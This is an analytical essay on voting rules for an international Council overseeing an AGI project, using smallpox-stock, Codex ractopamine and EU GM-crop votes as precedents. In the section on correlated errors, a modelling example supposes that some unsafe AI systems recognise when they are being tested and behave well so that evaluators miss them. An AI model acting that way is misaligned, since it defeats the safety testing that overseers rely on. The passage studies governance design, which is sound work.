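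When that vote came, the United States wanted an open-ended research programme. *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (Tucker, 2009) recounts that India insisted that work with the live virus cease at the end of 2002 unless the Assembly decided to extend it. For three years, the default favoured those who wanted the research to end. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, the Assembly extended the programme indefinitely in May 2002. Under *Smallpox eradication* (World Health Assembly, 2002), members would set a new destruction date once the research results allowed consensus on one, so the laboratories have kept the virus by default since then.

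In 2006, 46 African states, supported by Jordan, Iran and Thailand, proposed a deadline of June 2010 for destroying the smallpox virus stocks. The United States, Russia and a few others blocked it. The World Health Assembly tried again in 2011, after a review had found no essential public health reason to keep the virus. Iran said that any vote should be by secret ballot, then agreed to seek consensus first. Fifty states negotiated in private for more than five hours without agreeing, and the Assembly postponed the question for three years. *WHA defers to 2014 decision on smallpox virus stocks destruction* (Lim, 2011) gives a detailed account of the 2011 meeting. It was written for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

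WHO's rules did not require consensus. Each member state has one vote, and the Assembly can decide by a majority, or by two thirds on important questions. The veto came from the Assembly's custom of usually deciding by consensus, which members could have set aside. Tucker points out that any member could have called for a vote. Iran suggested one, but the other governments rejected the idea, according to a Reuters report cited in CIDRAP's *Smallpox virus destruction talks falter at WHA*.

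A vote in 2011 might still have gone the other way. Of the governments Lim lists, including those represented by regional groups, about 60 favoured keeping the stocks for the time being and about 30 wanted prompt destruction or a firm date for it. The need for consensus also blocked a United States draft that would have authorised further research and delayed the next progress report for five years. The United States lost little, because it kept its stocks of the virus anyway.

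Physical control of the smallpox virus mattered at least as much as the Assembly's procedures. Russia moved its stock from Moscow to Siberia in 1994 without WHO's approval, and most experts believed it would never destroy all of its samples, whatever the Assembly decided. The United States missed the 2026 Assembly and has lost its voting rights for 2027 because of unpaid dues, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. It still has its stock in Atlanta, which a WHO team inspected that spring (WHO, 2026). A Council that voted to stop an AGI project would face the same difficulty if the country hosting the data centres refused to switch them off.

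More recent delays have had wider support. In 2018 the United States approved the first smallpox drug, and that September most of WHO's expert advisers thought developing more drugs still required the live virus, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). Outbreaks of mpox, a related disease, then made the research useful for patients. At WHO's Executive Board meeting in January 2024, the African states welcomed the advice to continue research on antiviral drugs, while Thailand still wanted the virus destroyed, as WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024) records.

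The consensus requirement therefore explains the 2006 deadlock fairly well, but the later delays less well. It is also unclear whether keeping the smallpox virus was a mistake. In 2014, workers found six forgotten vials of it in a Maryland laboratory (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*), so destroying the authorised stocks would not have removed every sample. But if an accident had made destruction urgent, the consensus requirement would have let a few governments delay it.

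### One mistaken member

A country can also block a safe step, or keep a dangerous one going, through an honest mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). For example, several scientists might know how to make a virus more contagious, and each must decide whether to publish. All of them mean well, but they make errors in judging the benefits and dangers. A single publication releases the information, so the outcome depends on whoever is most mistakenly optimistic. The more scientists who know the method, the more likely one is to publish when nobody should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The same problem arises when any one person can prevent something that would have been worth doing.

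Suppose each member of a Council of nine misjudges 10% of unsafe systems as safe and 10% of safe systems as unsafe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one member misjudges a given system is 1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 61%. The chance that all nine do is 0.1<sup>9</sup>, or one in a billion.

| Votes needed to go ahead | Unsafe system approved, independent errors | Unsafe system approved, shared blind spot | Safe system blocked, independent errors |
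|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of nine | 61% | 42% | One in a billion |
| Five of nine | 0.09% | 5.0% | 0.09% |
| All nine | One in a billion | 5.0% | 61% |

The first row also applies to a Council that needs unanimity to stop, because one mistaken member is enough to keep an unsafe system running. Requiring unanimity to go ahead almost eliminates that error, but it also makes the Council block most safe systems.

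Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of going ahead now. If the Council considers equal numbers of safe and unsafe systems, and errors are independent, unanimity does better than a simple majority when the loss is more than about 690 times the benefit. A Council that tolerated a risk of 0.1% would be treating the loss as 999 times the benefit, so it would be right to choose unanimity.

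The third column assumes that the members' errors are not all independent. One unsafe system in 20 recognises when it is being tested and behaves well, so all nine members miss the danger because they rely on the same tests. They also make independent errors on the other systems, which keeps each member's overall error rate at 10%. Unanimity now approves 5% of unsafe systems, only half the share that a single member would approve, and a simple majority approves only slightly more than unanimity. The loss would have to be about 15,000 times the benefit to justify unanimity's extra false alarms.

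### Votes that matter only when everyone else says yes

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that someone who could act alone should consider why nobody else has acted. If the others have seen similar evidence and held back, they probably had reasons. This reasoning makes a lone enthusiast more careful, but it can also make a lone sceptic less careful.

Voters who want the best result need to consider only the cases where their own vote would change it, as Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues explain in *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions* (2014). Under unanimity, a no vote changes the result only if everybody else votes yes. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this idea to juries and argued that requiring a unanimous verdict could convict more innocent people than majority rule would.

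To see how this could happen on a Council, suppose that half of the systems it considers are unsafe and that every member would accept a risk of 0.1%. Each member runs its own test, which is right 90% of the time. One member's test produces a warning. On that evidence alone, there is a 90% chance that the system is unsafe, so the member should vote no.

But its vote matters only if the other eight vote yes. If they vote according to their tests, all eight tests must have been clean. One clean result cancels the warning, and each of the other seven multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. Those odds are then 9<sup>7</sup> to one, or about 4.8 million to one. Even member 1 of the example council would accept that risk, so the member with the warning should vote yes.

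If everyone reasoned this way, all nine would vote yes whatever their tests showed. A member would then learn nothing from the other eight votes, so one that saw a warning should vote no. In the stable outcome, members that see a warning vote yes about 22% of the time. An unsafe system would then win all nine votes about once in 58,000 attempts, compared with once in a billion if everyone voted honestly. The Council would still block 52% of safe systems.

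Even so, this Council would approve unsafe systems about 50 times less often than nine members voting honestly under a simple majority. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's conclusion that unanimity can approve more unsafe systems than a majority depends on the size of the group and on how much risk its members accept. With 17 members and the same assumptions, unanimity would approve one in 39,000 unsafe systems, while a majority of honest voters would approve one in 87,000. Extra members make a majority more reliable, but under unanimity they give each member more reason to ignore its own warning.

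The argument also holds only if the tests are independent. If the other eight governments all relied on one report, their yes votes would count as only one clean result. The member's own warning would cancel that result, leaving an even chance that the system was unsafe, so the member should vote no. Governments also have a reason to vote no that the model leaves out. A minister who approved a system against the advice of the country's own experts would have to explain that decision if something went wrong.

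Some people do vote as the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey put volunteers in groups of three or six and gave each person a private clue that was right 70% of the time. When the equivalent of a conviction required a unanimous vote and the group could not confer, people whose clue pointed to innocence cast between about a third and a half of their votes for conviction. But contrary to the theory, the groups still made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. People voted somewhat erratically, and a single stray vote for acquittal could prevent a conviction.

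Members may also do less to find out whether a system is safe. Elbittar and colleagues made volunteers in committees of three or seven pay for their clues, and fewer bought one under unanimity than under majority rule. Many voted without any information. A government that expected eight others to test a system might likewise decide not to pay for its own tests.

### Talking before the vote

Members of real councils talk before they vote, so a member that has seen a warning can tell the others. Peter Coughlan made this reply in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), arguing that if jurors have similar standards of proof and can hold a straw poll first, they have no reason to hide what they know, and unanimity works well. If Council members had the same risk tolerance and shared all their test results, they would reach the same estimate and vote the same way.

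Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Without discussion, the rules produced clearly different decisions. When people could exchange messages, they mostly told the truth, the differences between the rules shrank, and decisions improved under every rule. This held even in groups whose members wanted different things.

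Discussion helps less when people have to pay for it. In *The Value of Consensus*, Puca, Saral and Sepe (2022) had groups of five guess the contents of a box, and charged some groups for the time they spent chatting. They tested simple majority and two kinds of unanimity. In one kind, all five had to agree on either answer, and they earned almost nothing if they failed to agree. In the other, one answer won unless all five voted against it, much as a Council's work might stop unless every member approved it. When talking cost money, groups that had to agree on either answer still talked almost every time and made the best decisions. Groups with a default answer talked less and made the worst decisions.

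Part of the difference came from the experiment's design, because Puca and colleagues also used the voting rule to decide when a group could talk. With a default answer, all five members had to agree to start a conversation, and any one could end it. A Council could avoid this by letting any member open a discussion, whatever the rule for the final vote.

A harder problem is that Council members tolerate different levels of risk. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen showed in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006) that unanimity gives everyone a reason to share all their information only if they all know they want the same thing. Suppose member 9 of the example council privately finds a flaw that raises its risk estimate from 0.0005% to 2%. It would still approve the run, since it tolerates 5%. If it told the others, most of them would vote no, so it has a reason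 to keep quiet. The most tolerant members are therefore the most likely to hide bad news. The volunteers in Goeree and Yariv's experiment were more honest than this reasoning suggests, but they had much less to gain from silence than a government that badly wanted a new system.

### Agreement that depends on disagreement

Even a sincere unanimous vote can be misleading. Suppose one member estimates the risk of a training run at 0.01% and tolerates 0.02%, while another estimates it at 3% and tolerates 5%. Both approve. But if they discussed their estimates and settled on the average, about 1.5%, the first would refuse. The first would also refuse if they settled on the geometric mean, which gives much less weight to the higher figure, because that is about 0.17%, more than eight times what the first member would accept.

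The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016). Under the Pareto principle, a group should prefer one option to another if all its members do. Mongin argued that the principle is not compelling when people agree only because their differences over facts and values happen to cancel out. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler had earlier given the example of two men who agree to fight a duel because each is sure he will win. At least one of them must be wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to let the duel go ahead.

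If every member of the example council estimated the risk at half its own tolerance, all nine would vote yes. Their estimates would range from 0.0005% to 2.5%, with an average of 0.49%. If they all adopted that average and voted again, only members 6 to 9 would approve the run, which is short of even a simple majority. Requiring unanimity therefore limits the risk to 0.001% only when members agree on how large the risk is.

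Governments that estimate a high risk from the project may well also tolerate a high risk. A government that thinks advanced AI is hard to control will expect more risk from both the project's system and a rival's, so it will tolerate more risk from the project to avoid waiting. A government that thinks control is easy will give low figures for both its estimate and its tolerance.

Some would defend the first vote by arguing that each government is entitled to rely on its own judgment, and averaging works poorly if one government has much better information. But a member that tolerates a 0.02% risk would surely want to know that a partner with access to the same system put the risk at 3%. If members had to publish their estimates before voting, they would at least discover the disagreement.

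### Buying a veto

A member can also trade its veto for concessions on other matters. The European Union requires unanimity for decisions on tax and some other matters. In late 2022, Hungary was holding up an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. The European Commission had proposed freezing €7.5 billion of EU funds for Hungary because of concerns about corruption, and the other governments could approve the freeze without Hungary's vote. On 12 December, the governments settled these disputes together. Hungary dropped its objections to the loan and the tax, and the others reduced the freeze to €6.3 billion and approved Hungary's plan for spending €5.8 billion in recovery money. The official reason for the smaller freeze was Hungary's anti-corruption reforms, but the timing suggests that its vetoes helped.

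On a Council, such payments would add to the benefit a government sees in going ahead. If there is no outside danger, doubling the benefit would raise member 1's tolerance only from 0.001% to about 0.002%. To win its vote for a run with a 0.1% risk, the other members would have to offer about 100 times the original benefit. They would also have to pay members 2 and 3, whose tolerances are below 0.1%.

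Paying a member to drop its veto could be affordable, because the benefit it originally expected might be small. A country with little AI industry might expect hardly anything from a training run, and a trade agreement or a security guarantee could easily be worth 100 times as much to its government. The payment would not make the system any safer, and people in countries outside the project would bear the extra risk without receiving any of the money. Members that knew they could be paid for their agreement would also have a reason to exaggerate their fears, which would make sincere warnings harder to recognise. If stopping required unanimity, the member most eager to continue could demand payment for agreeing to stop.

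Bargaining can also reduce the risk itself. Instead of paying member 1 to accept a training run, the others could offer better security, a smaller increase in capability or another round of tests. In 2009, Tucker proposed a bargain over smallpox that combined such concessions with payments. The United States and Russia would destroy most of their samples, keeping perhaps ten strains each, and would end research with the live virus once regulators had approved two drugs. They would also let other countries make the resulting medicines without paying for the patents, and would help poorer countries detect outbreaks. The governments never agreed to it. If bargaining failed in an AGI project, the members that wanted to go ahead could leave and build the system without the country that objected.

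## Majority, supermajority and weighted voting

A majority rule removes the veto, so a single reluctant member can no longer demand concessions in exchange for its agreement. In the example council, a simple majority sets the limit at 0.2%, the most risk that member 5 would accept. Member 5 decides the outcome only because four members would accept less risk and four would accept more.

### How strongly the losers object

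A vote records whether a member would accept a risk, but not how much the member expects to gain or lose. If there is no dangerous rival, a member that sees a benefit *B* and tolerates a risk of up to *t* expects to gain *B*(1 − *p*/*t*) from a step with risk *p*. Its expected gain is therefore never more than *B*, but its expected loss can be many times *B* if the risk is far above *t*.

Suppose all nine members agree that a training run carries a 0.15% risk of catastrophe, each expects the same benefit from it, and they differ only in how bad they think a catastrophe would be. The run is approved by five votes to four. Together, the five members who voted for it expect to gain 3.7 times the benefit each member expects from the run. Member 1, who voted against it, expects to lose 149 times that benefit, and the four opponents together expect to lose about 45 times as much as the five supporters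 expect to gain.

The same tolerances could also arise if all nine members feared a catastrophe equally but expected different benefits, perhaps because some have large AI industries and others have none. The vote would still be five to four, but the winners would gain about 19 times as much as the losers lost. A simple majority sets the limit at 0.2% in both cases, whereas adding up the nine governments' gains and losses would justify a limit of about 0.008% in the first case and about 1% in the second.

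The Council could ask its members how strongly they feel, but nobody could check the answers. If the Council set the limit at the average of the declared tolerances, member 9 could raise it from about 1% to about 6% by claiming to tolerate 50% instead of 5%. The same false claim would not change the limit under majority rule.

### A higher bar for going up than for coming down

Majority rule also treats setting the limit too high as no worse than setting it too low. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) worked out what the voting rule should be when one mistake is worse than the other. His example was geoengineering by aircraft, which would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. This might cost around $8 billion a year, so a country suffering badly from heat could do it alone and change the climate for everyone.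 Without an agreement, the world would get as much cooling as the keenest country wanted. Weitzman calls that country the free driver.

In his model, each country has a preferred level of cooling. It loses λ for every unit of cooling above that level and 1 − λ for every unit below it, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 3/4, a unit too much is three times as bad as a unit too little. Countries prefer different levels but share the same λ, and the best level is the one that minimizes their total loss.

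Weitzman considered a rule in which raising the level takes at least a share λ of the votes and lowering it takes at least a share 1 − λ. He proved that a level is best exactly when no vote under this rule would change it. When λ is 1/2, this is ordinary majority rule.

The proof compares the gains and losses from a small change. With 100 voters and a λ of 3/4, each voter who already has enough loses three points from an extra unit, and each voter who wants more gains one. If 80 want more, raising the level gives them 80 points in total and the other 20 lose 60, so the level should rise. If 70 want more and 30 want less, lowering it gives the 30 a total of 90 points and the 70 lose 70, so it should fall. Gains and losses balance when 75 want more and 25 do not, so a rule that needs 75 votes to raise the level and 25 to lower it would change the level in the same way.

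In general, if a share *F* of voters already have enough, raising the level by one unit changes the average loss by

λ*F* − (1 − λ)(1 − *F*) = *F* − (1 − λ).

Raising the level helps as long as *F* is below 1 − λ, meaning that more than a share λ of voters want a higher level. *F* never falls as the level rises, so once raising the level stops helping, raising it further can't help either.

For geoengineering, Weitzman suggested requiring three quarters of the votes to increase the cooling and one quarter to reduce it, with votes in proportion to population. He called three quarters somewhat arbitrary, and said that a more cautious person might prefer four fifths and a less cautious one two thirds. He also pointed out that such rules give no voter or group of voters a reason to misstate the level they want.

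The table shows his rule applied to the example council, assuming that the members vote on the Council's risk limit and each wants the limit to equal its own tolerance.

| How much worse it is to overdo than to underdo | Votes to advance | Votes to retreat | Effective limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad, or up to 1.25 times as bad | 5 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 1.25 to 2 times | 6 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2 to 3.5 times | 7 | 3 | 0.05% |
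| 3.5 to 8 times | 8 | 2 | 0.01% |
| More than 8 times | 9 | 1 | 0.001% |

If taking too much risk is three times as bad as taking too little, seven Council members must agree to advance, and any three can order a retreat. If it is more than eight times as bad, the Council must be unanimous to advance, and any one member can order a retreat.

In each row, whenever a run lacks the votes to start, its opponents have the votes to stop it. The effective limit on risk is therefore the same for planned runs and those already under way, unlike when every decision needs unanimity. The rules in the middle rows also block far fewer safe systems than a veto would. If each member independently misjudges one safe system in ten, a seven-vote rule blocks about 5% of safe systems, compared with 61% under unanimity.

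### Applying the rule to a catastrophe

λ measures how much worse it is for a member if the Council's limit is above its tolerance than if the limit is the same distance below. Using the ratio of a catastrophe's harm to a step's benefit as λ would count the catastrophe twice, because each member has already used that ratio to set its tolerance. Every member of the example council puts the ratio above eight, and even member 9, which tolerates a 5% risk, puts it at 19. Confusing the ratio with λ would therefore make the last row of the table seem to require unanimity.

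When a run's risk is close to a member's tolerance, wrongly approving the run is about as bad for that member as wrongly blocking it, which would point to a simple majority. Member 4, for example, tolerates a 0.1% risk. It loses a tenth of the benefit *B* if the project approves a run with a 0.11% risk, and the same amount if the project blocks a run with a 0.09% risk. When the risk is far from the tolerance, the two mistakes can differ greatly. Member 4 loses *B* if the project blocks a run with no risk, but 49 times as much if it approves a run with a 5% risk.

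No single λ describes both situations, so the theorem does not give the right threshold for an AGI project. Weitzman also admitted that his result depends on giving everyone the same straight-line losses, and that he had no strong foundation for doing so. Still, one reason for a threshold above one half is that large errors matter most, and a member can lose far more from a large error towards risk than from one towards caution.

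His rule also depends on being able to reverse a decision to advance. Stratospheric particles do not stay up for long. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree for only a year or two. An AGI project could abandon a training run or withdraw a model from its own machines, but it could not recall published weights or undo a pandemic. A minority's power to order a retreat therefore helps only with dangers that give some warning. Suppose a training run carried a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, half of that risk came from dangers that gave enough warning, and three members always acted on the warning in time. The risk would fall to 0.1%, and only the vote to advance would protect against what remained.

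The model also does not explain why countries would accept such a rule, as Weitzman conceded. He thought agreement would be slightly easier on geoengineering than on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, because cooling is so cheap that countries would not have to settle who pays first. But members of an AGI project would have to share very large costs, and the countries that paid the most would probably want the most votes.

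Weitzman would ideally have countries choose the voting threshold λ at a constitutional convention, before they knew which of them would want more geoengineering and which less. An AGI project would have trouble recreating those conditions, because its founders would already know which countries led in AI. They might still find it easier to agree on a threshold before the first training run than during an argument about a particular run.

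### Votes in proportion to investment

About 20% of the intergovernmental organisations founded in the decades after the Second World War gave some members more votes than others, according to Forethought's overview of voting structures. Powerful states join such bodies more readily, but weaker members are more at risk of being exploited and compliance tends to be lower. The overview suggests that the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, lost the United States as a member by refusing weighted voting.

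Forethought's Intelsat for AGI ties votes to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries outside the project that had stopped training frontier models would receive 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could also buy shares but would have no votes.

With 52% of the votes, the United States could by itself approve any training run that falls within the scaling policy, and no proposal could pass without its support. Major decisions, such as deployment, need two thirds of the votes. Approval of a member's own large training runs outside the project is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently authorise such runs on its own territory by its own vote, provided it accepted oversight to verify that the models could not automate AI research.

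To win a major decision, the United States would need another 14.7% of the votes. The other eight founders have 15%, so they could provide enough if they all agreed. But if the holders of the remaining 33% had votes and sided with the United States, the total would be 85%, and a deployment would pass even if every other founder opposed it.

The plan guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founders, six of the nine, to agree to any major decision, whatever their shares. The United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision. The summary of the plan includes this condition, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out. The omission may be an oversight in a rough draft, but without the condition the allies could lose their say over deployment.

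Selling shares to companies would weaken the allies further. If companies bought all 23%, only 77% of shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. Under the draft treaty, it could then decide alone to deploy a model, release its weights or amend the treaty, because amendments are also major decisions.

This calculation assumes that the 10% set aside for countries outside the project carries votes, but the plan is unclear on this. If that 10% carries no votes, companies would have to buy only 12% of the shares for the United States to reach two thirds. The project would also sell the shares in stages. Unless unsold shares counted in the total, the United States would start with at least 67.5% of the votes, and might still hold that much through the first deployments.

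Intelsat, the satellite consortium that inspired the plan, avoided this problem. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. But important decisions also required a fixed number of votes from other members, so the United States would have needed its allies' support even with a larger share. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%. An AGI treaty could similarly require votes from members other than the largest.

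### The example council with one dominant member

Weighted voting can make a council more or less cautious, depending on how the votes are distributed. Suppose member 8 of the example council, which tolerates a 2% risk, has 52% of the votes and the other eight members have 6% each. If the members agree on how risky a training run is, member 8 can by itself approve any run with a risk of up to 2%, ten times the limit under a simple majority with equal votes. A run with a 1.5% risk would go ahead even though seven of the nine members objected.

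A deployment needs two thirds of the votes, so member 8 must find three allies with 6% each. The most willing are members 9, 7 and 6. Member 6 tolerates the least risk of the three, 0.5%, so that is the limit. If six of the nine members must also agree, the limit drops to member 4's tolerance, 0.1%. The table repeats the calculation with other members holding the dominant share.

| Member with 52% of the votes | Training | Deployment, by votes alone | Deployment, if six members must also agree |
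|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 (tolerates 0.001%) | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Member 5 (tolerates 0.2%) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Member 8 (tolerates 2%) | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A very cautious dominant member would make the project as cautious as unanimity does. But tying votes to shares makes the dominant member more likely to tolerate risk, because shares also bring profits. The largest investor would expect the largest benefit from each step while facing the same catastrophe as everyone else. Unlike equal votes, weighted votes take some account of how strongly members feel, but only of how much they want to go ahead. A poor country that intensely feared a catastrophe could not afford many votes.

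If member 8 held 67.5% of the votes, as the United States could, the risk limit for deployment by votes alone would rise from 0.5% to 2%. Requiring six members to agree as well would keep the limit at 0.1%, which is 20 times lower, but the draft treaty has no such requirement.

That clause would not affect training. It also would not help members halt a run, because halting is not on the list of major decisions and seems to need a simple majority. With member 8 opposed, the others would have only 48% of the votes, so the run would continue until the risk estimate passed 2%, unless one of their leaders used a kill switch. Under Weitzman's rule with λ at 3/4, a quarter of the votes could stop the run, and any five of the smaller members would have enough.

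### A food standard passed by two votes

International bodies have voted on risks before, though much smaller ones. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, run jointly by WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, sets international food standards. It normally adopts them by consensus (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*), but for several years its members could not agree on ractopamine, a drug that promotes growth in pigs and cattle and keeps pigs lean.

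The United States wanted Codex to set maximum residue limits for ractopamine in meat. The European Union banned the drug and opposed any international limit that implied it was safe. The dispute mattered for trade, because World Trade Organization agreements presume that national rules based on Codex standards are lawful. In 2011, a proposal to vote on the limits by secret ballot failed by 68 votes to 59.

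The members met again in Rome in July 2012 and still failed to reach consensus. Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot, according to the US agriculture department's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Members agreed by 68 to 64 to hold a vote, then adopted the limits by 69 to 67. Seven countries abstained, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012). If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 votes.

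The two sides disagreed about whether their dispute was scientific. An independent expert committee convened by WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization found that residues within the limits would not harm people. USDA said that the experts had settled nearly all the scientific questions and that opponents were mainly raising non-scientific consumer concerns. But the EU's own food safety agency thought the data insufficient to set a limit or rule out a health risk, according to the European Commission's statement after the vote (3tres3, *Statement by the EU on ractopamine*, 2012). European governments also cited animal welfare. The opponents therefore had both a higher risk estimate and other reasons to object, and a count of 69 to 67 could not show how much each contributed to the opposition.

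Winning the vote changed less than the exporters had hoped. The EU immediately said it would keep its ban, and it reported that China, Russia and India also opposed the drug, according to FoodNavigator's *EU opposes ractopamine limit* (2012). Taiwan accepted the Codex limit for cuts of beef that year but still refused pork containing ractopamine six years later, the Taipei Times (2018) reported. China still had its ban in October 2025, as the American pork producers' association complained in a submission to the US government (NPPC, 2025). China had promised in a trade agreement with the United States to assess the risk of ractopamine in pork, but had not done so after more than five years.

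European governments concluded that the narrow margin had damaged Codex. A draft statement in the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) said that adopting standards by slim majorities "undermines the credibility and universal acceptance of the standards". Some delegations wanted Codex to require a large majority whenever it could not avoid a vote. USDA reported that the United States, which had been on the winning side, also considered voting a rare exception to the principle of consensus.

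Codex kept the simple majority. In November 2023, after more than a decade of debate, it set limits for another growth promoter, zilpaterol, by 88 votes to 49 (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023). That was 64% of the votes cast, four votes short of two thirds. A two-thirds rule would have blocked the limits for both drugs, even though experts had found the residues safe.

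Codex can survive narrow votes because the countries that lose can still refuse the meat at their borders, each according to its own risk tolerance. Countries that lost a vote on a training run could not keep out its consequences, so they would have much more reason to resist a decision passed by two votes.

### When neither side has enough votes

A supermajority rule can leave a question undecided, as has often happened in EU votes on genetically modified (GM) crops. Before a company can sell a GM crop in the EU, the European Food Safety Authority assesses its safety, the European Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on the draft. Since November 2014, a qualified majority has meant at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission must adopt its draft if a qualified majority is in favour, and cannot adopt it if a qualified majority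 is against. Any other result counts as "no opinion", and the states vote again in an appeal committee. If they are still deadlocked, the Commission decides.

The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) reports that every vote on authorising a GM product ended without an opinion in the twelve years after the EU adopted its 2003 law on GM food and feed. In an informal vote in 2014, nineteen governments opposed growing a GM maize called 1507, five supported it and four abstained. The nineteen still fell short of a qualified majority because larger countries' votes counted for more.

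The Commission could not leave such cases open indefinitely, because the law gives applicants a right to a decision within a reasonable time. In 2013, an EU court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully by leaving an application pending after a deadlock. The Commission also found it hard to refuse a product that the scientists considered safe. But the legal duty to decide did not always produce a quick decision. By April 2015, fourteen months after the vote, the Commission had still not authorised maize 1507.

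Governments may have found this arrangement convenient, since they could abstain and let the Commission take the blame. In 2016, after a similar deadlock over the weedkiller glyphosate, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker complained that the rules forced the Commission to decide when governments could not, and said "that is not democracy". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) was meant to make deadlocks rarer by changing how the appeal committee worked. Between 2011 and 2015, that committee failed to resolve 36 of the 40 cases it received. Across all EU committees, only about 2% of opinions in 2015 ended in deadlock, but deadlocks were concentrated in disputes about health and safety.

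The pattern continued in 2026 with another GM maize, NK603 × T25. Governments delivered no opinion on renewing its authorisation, either in April or on appeal in June (European Parliament, 2026). The Commission renewed it on 29 June, and the Parliament then objected by 460 votes to 189 (HowTheyVote.eu, *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)*, 2026).

An AGI project could create the same kind of deadlock by requiring a two-thirds majority both to approve a step and to refuse one. If each member of the example council had one vote, six would approve any run with an agreed risk of up to 0.1%, and six would refuse any run above 0.5%. Between those figures, there would be too few votes either to approve or to refuse. If the project's managers then had the final say and wanted to continue, the effective limit would be 0.5%, even though the treaty appeared to require a two-thirds majority for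 approval. Weitzman's rule leaves no such gap, because the share of votes needed to raise the limit and the share needed to lower it add up to one.

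## Leaving the decision to a technical board

An AGI project could leave decisions about how much catastrophic risk to accept to a technical board instead of having member governments vote on them. When European governments voted on GM crops, they already had a scientific assessment of each product, and many voted against approval.

### From safety case to vote

Hastings-Woodhouse describes such a board in detail for her US project, and a decision could take much the same path in an international one.

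Suppose the developers want to start a training run larger than any before it. They write a safety case, including an emergency plan. A separate risk monitoring team estimates how likely the run is to lead to each bad outcome, adds up the total risk of catastrophe, and forecasts the risk several steps ahead. An audit team looks for gaps in the project's safety work. The board then compares the estimated risk with its limit and votes. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority for minor decisions that the board can reverse, such as approving a new testing method. More serious decisions, such as using a new model internally or resuming training after a pause, would need a supermajority.

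An act of Congress would give the board the power to forbid a step. Several American precedents are weaker. In 1945, four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which counselled the president on nuclear matters, but they were not full members and it did not have to follow their advice. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees nuclear weapons facilities today, and the Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the closest model, because its policies are binding.

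Her board would rule only on technical safety. It could halt a model's development, but it would not decide how to negotiate with an adversary afterwards. She admits that nobody can completely separate these decisions, since fear of a competitor could lead the experts to accept more risk without noticing.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants to keep estimating a risk separate from deciding whether to accept it. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council distinguished the two because deciding involves value judgments about what people should give up to avoid a danger. The council did not recommend assigning the tasks to separate staff, because the two groups might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI justify the separation.

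Under this proposal, a technical board would set the limit on catastrophic risk. Knowing how models behave helps experts estimate the chance that one will escape human control, but it does not qualify them to decide whether a country should accept a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. In a national project, a legislature could delegate that choice to a board. An international board would be choosing on behalf of governments that disagree about how much risk to accept, so the Council has a better claim to set the limit.

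### When governments choose the experts

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing her board in a similar way.

If each of the nine governments appointed one expert, they would tend to pick people who share their outlook. If the experts voted on whether a run was "safe enough", the result would probably resemble a vote of the Council. Asking them only for the probability of a catastrophe would help, but an expert whose government badly wanted the run could still give a low figure. The founders could reduce governments' influence by drawing candidates from a list compiled by several national academies, appointing them for fixed terms and denying governments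 the power to recall them.

Giving the board access to information could be harder. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would see everything that contractors on site can see. If most of the data centres were in the United States, foreign experts would need American security clearances, and the United States could limit what they learned. The treaty would have to guarantee access for all board members, or some would know much more than others.

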